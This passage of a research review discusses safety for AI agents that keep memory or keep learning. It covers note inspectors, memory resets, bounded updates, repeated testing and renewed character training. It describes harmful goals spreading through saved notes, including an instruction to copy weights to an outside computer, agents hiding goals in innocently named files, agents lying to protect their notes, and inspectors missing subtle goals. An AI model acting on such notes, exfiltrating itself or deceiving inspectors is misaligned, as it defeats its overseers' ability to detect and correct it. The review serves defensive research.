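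Most of the newer models in the investment fund experiment resisted pressure that had changed older ones, and agents in the memory experiments were less likely to carry out the more harmful goals. These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern what agents read. Other experiments show that changing a model's weights through retraining can still weaken its good character, so robust character training is a stronger defence for agents whose weights stay frozen.

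Another advantage is that people can read notes. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that an agent that stores its goals in ordinary language is more predictable, because we can understand it in terms of beliefs, desires and plans, much as we understand people. Subramani and colleagues add that notes would let an overseer see what an agent knows as well as what it is doing. One reader of their post suggested that an agent's choices about what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake.

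This advantage depends on the notes being honest and informative. An agent might keep its real reasons out of its notes, and a harmful rule can look like an ordinary office policy. Text is also easy to copy. Subramani and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent copies a few files to start new agents with the same personality, without access to the weights. They still prefer text to memories that people can't read.

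Lasting memory also allows lasting correction, and if agents share a store, one agent's warning can protect the rest. This happened in one test by Das and colleagues, in which a note contained an instruction for later agents to copy the model's weights to an outside computer. In the eleventh unrelated session, an agent used the same memory to warn that the instruction was malicious, and the behavior did not persist after that.

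Memory could also improve an agent's account of its own conduct. Researchers sometimes train models to confess when they have broken a rule. But software may remove a model's earlier reasoning from its context before anyone asks for a confession, so the model may lack the information it needs. With a detailed record of its work, an honest agent could explain what it did and why, but a dishonest one could use the record to invent a more convincing excuse.

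Finally, some values should change. For example, an agent that learned in training to give too much weight to rank, and could never revise its values, would keep deferring to senior staff even after seeing them mistreat patients. People have often improved their morals by noticing that a principle they already held applied more widely, and Ngo's examples of value systematisation include concern for a wider circle of beings.

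It doesn't follow that agents should revise their values on their own. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to say so if it comes to reject something after genuine reflection. An agent with memory could save its objection and the cases that led to it, and people could then decide whether to change the model.

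## Safeguards for agents that remember

Developers can't foresee everything an agent will save, so they also need ways to limit how it changes, detect harmful changes and undo them. Six design choices affect how well they can do this:

| Design choice | What it protects | Main cost | How far developers or researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes instead of weight updates | People can read, edit and delete what the agent has learned | Notes teach skills less well | Many experiments, but no direct safety comparison with weight updates |
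| Bounded instead of unbounded change | Earlier test results stay more relevant | The agent has less room to learn | Experiments on fine-tuned models |
| Separate instead of shared memory | A bad note reaches fewer agents | So does a good lesson | In commercial use, plus small experiments |
| Periodic resets | Bad habits in the notes disappear | So does useful experience | Proposal |
| Repeated testing during deployment | Developers can find drift before it gets worse | Staff time and computing power | In commercial use, but without published safety results |
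| Repeated character training | Training renews good behavior | Computing power and slower updates | Experiments with safety examples; a daily version is a proposal |

### Notes that people can read

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that future agents work much like Claude Code. Such an agent stores its memories as text, has to call a tool to write them, and reasons in words when it uses them. But if software selects memories by comparing embeddings, people can read each memory without being able to tell why the agent received it.

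*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that a summary of a toxic conversation could pass an automatic toxicity check and still make later agents more hostile than a neutral summary did.

Das and colleagues tested an inspector in their experiment on harmful goals that pass through memory. Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before the software saved it and rejected any that looked adversarial. Across 156 combinations of model and scenario, the inspector reduced the share of runs in which a later agent carried out the harmful goal from 71% to 34%.

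The inspector was better at catching blatant goals. Across all the scenarios, it lowered the rate from 48% to 14% for clearly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were wrong mainly in context. In one such case, an agent softened an email that its user had told it to send exactly as dictated. A note about softening emails can look like an ordinary office policy, and the inspector was given only the note, not the user's instructions.

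### Asking the agent to inspect its own memory

In the Redwood Research post on the spread of misaligned values, Alex Mallen proposes countermeasures based on the assumption that the agent was not badly misaligned at release. The developer can therefore almost always reset it to a reasonably safe state, and can also ask it for help. For example, the agent could write synthetic memory stores that contain bad ideas, so the developer could test how easily those ideas spread. The developer could also regularly ask the agent whether its real memory shows signs of a bad value spreading.

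Agents sometimes find such problems without being asked. In one of Das and colleagues' longer tests, the first agent to inherit a harmful instruction was working on an unrelated task when it checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. But in most of these tests, the goal remained effective through 100 later sessions.

Mallen sees a basic weakness in this kind of help, because an agent has to read a note to inspect it, and the note may persuade the agent. An agent that agrees with the value in the note may choose not to report it, so agents' help is most reliable while the value is still rare and may fail once the value has spread.

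Suppose an agent has gradually come to believe, from its own notes, that its developer mistreats AI systems. When the developer asks whether anything is wrong with the agent's memory, the agent might lie to protect the notes, or it might sincerely answer no because it thinks the notes are right. Mallen suggests that training agents to be honest would make them more helpful inspectors, but this would prevent only the lie. An honest agent might give a more useful answer to a specific question, such as whether any note would change how it responds to a shutdown order.

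Mallen also proposes two checks that don't depend on the agent's opinion. The first looks for unusual statistics, such as a note that many sessions suddenly start to mention. The second looks for notes that change an agent's behavior in worrying ways. A developer could find these by running the same task with and without each note. Mallen gives no test results for either check.

### Limiting how far an agent can change

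In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues call updates unbounded if they can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. They hope companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the public.

One way to bound a weight update is to add a penalty for giving different answers from the tested version:

penalty = β × Σ p_new(y) log[p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

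The sum runs over every possible answer y. p_old is the probability that the tested version gives that answer, p_new is the probability that the updated version does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions give every answer with the same probability.

In a hypothetical example, the tested version complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the updated version complies 50% of the time, the divergence between the two versions is about 1.6. If it complies 2% of the time, the divergence is 0.004. A penalty on divergence that prevents the first change may therefore do little to prevent the second, even though the second doubles the number of harmful answers.

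*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that this protection is fragile. It cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread beyond the subject of the training.

A developer can limit how many notes an agent keeps or retrieves. Zhao and colleagues found that agents generally behaved more safely when they retrieved fewer notes. But the limit doesn't reduce the effect of each note, and a single inherited instruction can make an agent delete a team's files.

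### Separate and shared memory

ChatGPT and Claude keep each account's memories separate, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). This protects privacy and keeps a bad note in one account from reaching another. The note can still affect later sessions in the same account.

Subramani and colleagues expect agents that learn on the job to share more of their memory, because communicating only through their contexts would be inefficient. They see an early example in coding agents that work on the same task and read the same CLAUDE.md file.

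In a 2024 study by Men and colleagues, cited in *Always-On Agents*, harmful content spread more readily among agents with shared memory than among agents with separate memories. Whether content spreads may also depend on the model. In *Memory Contagion*, a preference for long answers spread through the memory of an older DeepSeek model, but not through that of a newer one or of Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the Claude result comes from a single run. Rewriting the older model's stored records to remove the preference reduced its effect by about 90%.

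Mallen proposes splitting agents among several independent memory banks. If fifty agents share one bank, a bad note can reach all of them. With ten banks of five agents each, it can reach only five, as long as the banks stay separate. But a useful warning also reaches only five agents, and agents using the other banks may have to learn the same lesson from their own mistakes.

### What a reset has to cover

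Deleting notes should remove their influence on a model with frozen weights, but agents can also leave information elsewhere. Das and colleagues took away the memory tool and let ordinary files persist between sessions. The first agent wrote its harmful goal to a file in 74% of sessions, sometimes under an innocent name such as "handover". The later agent carried out the goal in 11% of runs. This rate was much lower than with the memory tool, mainly because the later agent had to find and open the file, whereas the software had loaded saved memories automatically.

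The results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed on its goal in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with memory, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on its goal in none of its 15 such scenarios.

In a later post, Mallen warns that misaligned tendencies could also spread through shared codebases. A complete reset would then have to cover the agent's notes, its files and any code it had written for other agents to use. That would be much more disruptive than clearing a memory store, because the company will need some of those files and some of that code.

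### A toy example of choosing a reset interval

No published experiment seems to have compared different reset intervals. The following toy example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. An agent becomes more useful as it gains experience, then levels off. Its weekly chance of a serious unsafe action also rises, either early or late:

| Week since reset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and later |
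|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in points | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of an unsafe action, early drift | 1% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Chance of an unsafe action, late drift | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 6% |

Suppose an unsafe action costs L points and the operator resets the agent every T weeks. The agent's average value per week is:

A(T) = (1/T) × Σ (u_t − L × p_t)

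The sum runs from week 1 to week T, u_t is the agent's usefulness in week t, and p_t is its chance of an unsafe action. If L is 200, for example, the fifth week with late drift is worth 10 − 200 × 0.01 = 8 points. The averages are:

| Weeks between resets | Early drift, L = 200 | Early drift, L = 100 | Late drift, L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
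| 4 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | −1.6 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 6 | −1.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 8 | −1.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

With late drift, the operator should reset the agent every five weeks, just before the risk climbs steeply. With early drift and a loss of 200 points, the best interval is one week.

If drift comes early but an unsafe action subtracts only 100 points, the operator does best by never resetting the agent. The average keeps rising toward 4 points because the risk returns soon after each reset, while the agent needs several weeks to become fully useful again.

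In Zhao and colleagues' online experiments, attack success rose early and stayed high, which resembles the early case. The simulated customer service agent that behaved well until round 60 is closer to the late case.

Memory resets work poorly against early drift, because resetting often enough to prevent it also removes most of the benefit of memory. Changing what the agent saves or retrieves may work better, although saving refusals made GPT-4o refuse too many harmless tasks. Resets work much better against late drift, but the operator has to find out when it begins, and several safe weeks may lead the operator to assume wrongly that the agent will stay safe.

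### Testing again during deployment

Repeated tests can show when drift begins, but each test uses some of a limited number of trials. Suppose a developer can run 3,000 trials a year. If it runs them all before release and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, as in the earlier example. If it spreads them over twelve monthly tests, each test has 250 trials, and a test with no failures only rules out rates above 1.2%.

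If the agents use ten separate memory banks and the developer tests each one every month, each test has only 25 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 11%. Separate banks limit how far a bad note can spread but make it harder to detect.

Cursor checks each new version of Composer, which shows that frequent testing is practical in at least one commercial product, though the company's published results don't cover safety.

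Mallen includes repeated testing among the measures that could remove much of the risk with little loss of ability. Mallen also wants companies to address in their risk reports whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment, instead of assuming that they do. Mallen considers the fact that bad values didn't spread among a company's earlier models weak evidence that its next model is safe, because newer models are more capable and may be better at planning and at avoiding detection.

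### A supervisor for models that train themselves

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to supervise models while they train themselves by inventing and solving problems. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reviews the invented tasks, the learner's reasoning and answers, and the results of running its code. It points out errors and risks without supplying solutions. The software summarises these comments and adds them to the learner's system prompt for later rounds.

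The learner's weights still change, but the supervisor's comments influence the examples it trains on. This table shows average attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests:

| Starting model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
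| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

ANCHOR produced the lowest rate after self-training in all six cases, but a fixed safety prompt achieved part of the improvement on its own. ANCHOR beat that prompt by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The smallest model still ended up much less safe than it started. Three models became safer through self-training even without a supervisor, unlike the models in the earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite.

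In another test, past feedback favors a wrong action. With ANCHOR, the Qwen3 8B model avoided copying that action in 73.2% of cases, up from 34.1%. The smallest model showed no improvement over unsupervised self-training.

Supervision had modest drawbacks. Compared with unsupervised self-training, average coding scores fell in two models and mathematics scores in three, but never by more than 1.8 points. Training steps took at most 16% longer. In the two models where the researchers varied how much material the supervisor reviewed, reviewing 30–40% of it gave most of the benefit.

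These results are encouraging for small models that practise on problems a computer can check. They are weaker evidence about an agent that learns from customers, because often no program can tell whether the agent treated a customer fairly. The experiment also did not test whether a similar supervisor would keep an agent's saved notes safe, because ANCHOR supervises changes to weights.

### Repeating safety training

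Developers can also repeat some of the training that made a model safe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested this on assistants that were trained further on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. This training raised the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the models' original safety training, the rate was about 2%.

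The safety examples used in this remedy made up less than 5% of the mixture. They also restored most of what the models had lost on tests of their values. After the chemistry training, models that had learned the desired values from the start of training did better than the others on the values tests, but they had no clear advantage against jailbreaks.

This experiment involved one round of training on one subject. A deployed agent might change thousands of times and encounter problems that the original safety examples don't cover.

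Subramani and colleagues propose doing a little character training each day, modeled on the retraining cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 for Cursor's Composer. Cursor's cycle does not include character training, and nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal.

At five hours per cycle, Cursor could release four or five versions a day. If character training ran only once a day, most of those versions would be released without a new round of it. Running it before every release would fix this but slow the cycle. Jackson and colleagues want each version to learn from its own sessions as far as possible, because training on an older version's sessions makes a behavior more likely to go too far.

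### Competition from agents that learn more freely

Safer designs will have little effect if customers prefer agents that learn in ways nobody can read. Mallen acknowledges that agents with readable memory may not be competitive. Subramani and colleagues expect developers to release open-source agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If these agents are much more capable, companies that prefer bounded updates may feel pressure to do the same.

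The strongest argument for weight updates concerns research that keeps building on its own discoveries. Subramani and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares such research to everything people have invented since 30,000 BC. Byrnes doubts that language models can do such research. But if they can, he argues, they will have to change their weights, because a context window can't replace centuries of knowledge about fields that were absent from training.

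Subramani and colleagues suggest that mathematics and cancer research might need unbounded updates. The mathematical results of 2026 make mathematics a less convincing example, though they don't rule out further training between attempts.

For ordinary office work, readable notes may be good enough. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay reports that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignores it. HunterJay expects models to keep getting better at using notes, and notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. These are one user's observations, and agents in the experiments lost ability by repeatedly rewriting their lessons, which is a reason for caution.

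Cursor's updates to Composer's weights, the best-documented commercial case, brought only a modest gain in one comparison, though small gains could add up if the company keeps retraining the model.

If developers adopt readable memory first, they could keep using it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that developers will build software that depends on text notes, share those notes between agents and read them to find bugs. A company that switched to unreadable memory would lose these benefits, so the new method would have to be much better to justify switching.

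Developers could also combine the two approaches. The same post describes a method by Biddulph and Carroll in which a second model studies an agent's successes and failures and writes an improved system prompt. People can read what the agent has learned, but the method doesn't perform as well as training the weights. The post therefore proposes using prompts for the lessons that matter most for safety and weight updates for the rest. But training on ordinary coding problems can also weaken refusals, so developers can't assume that the remaining lessons are harmless.

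Subramani and colleagues consider another possible outcome, in which companies let their most capable agents learn freely inside the company and regularly release tested snapshots to the public. Customers would get most of the new abilities in a version frozen before testing. The company's own staff would still work with the agents that had changed the most since their last tests.
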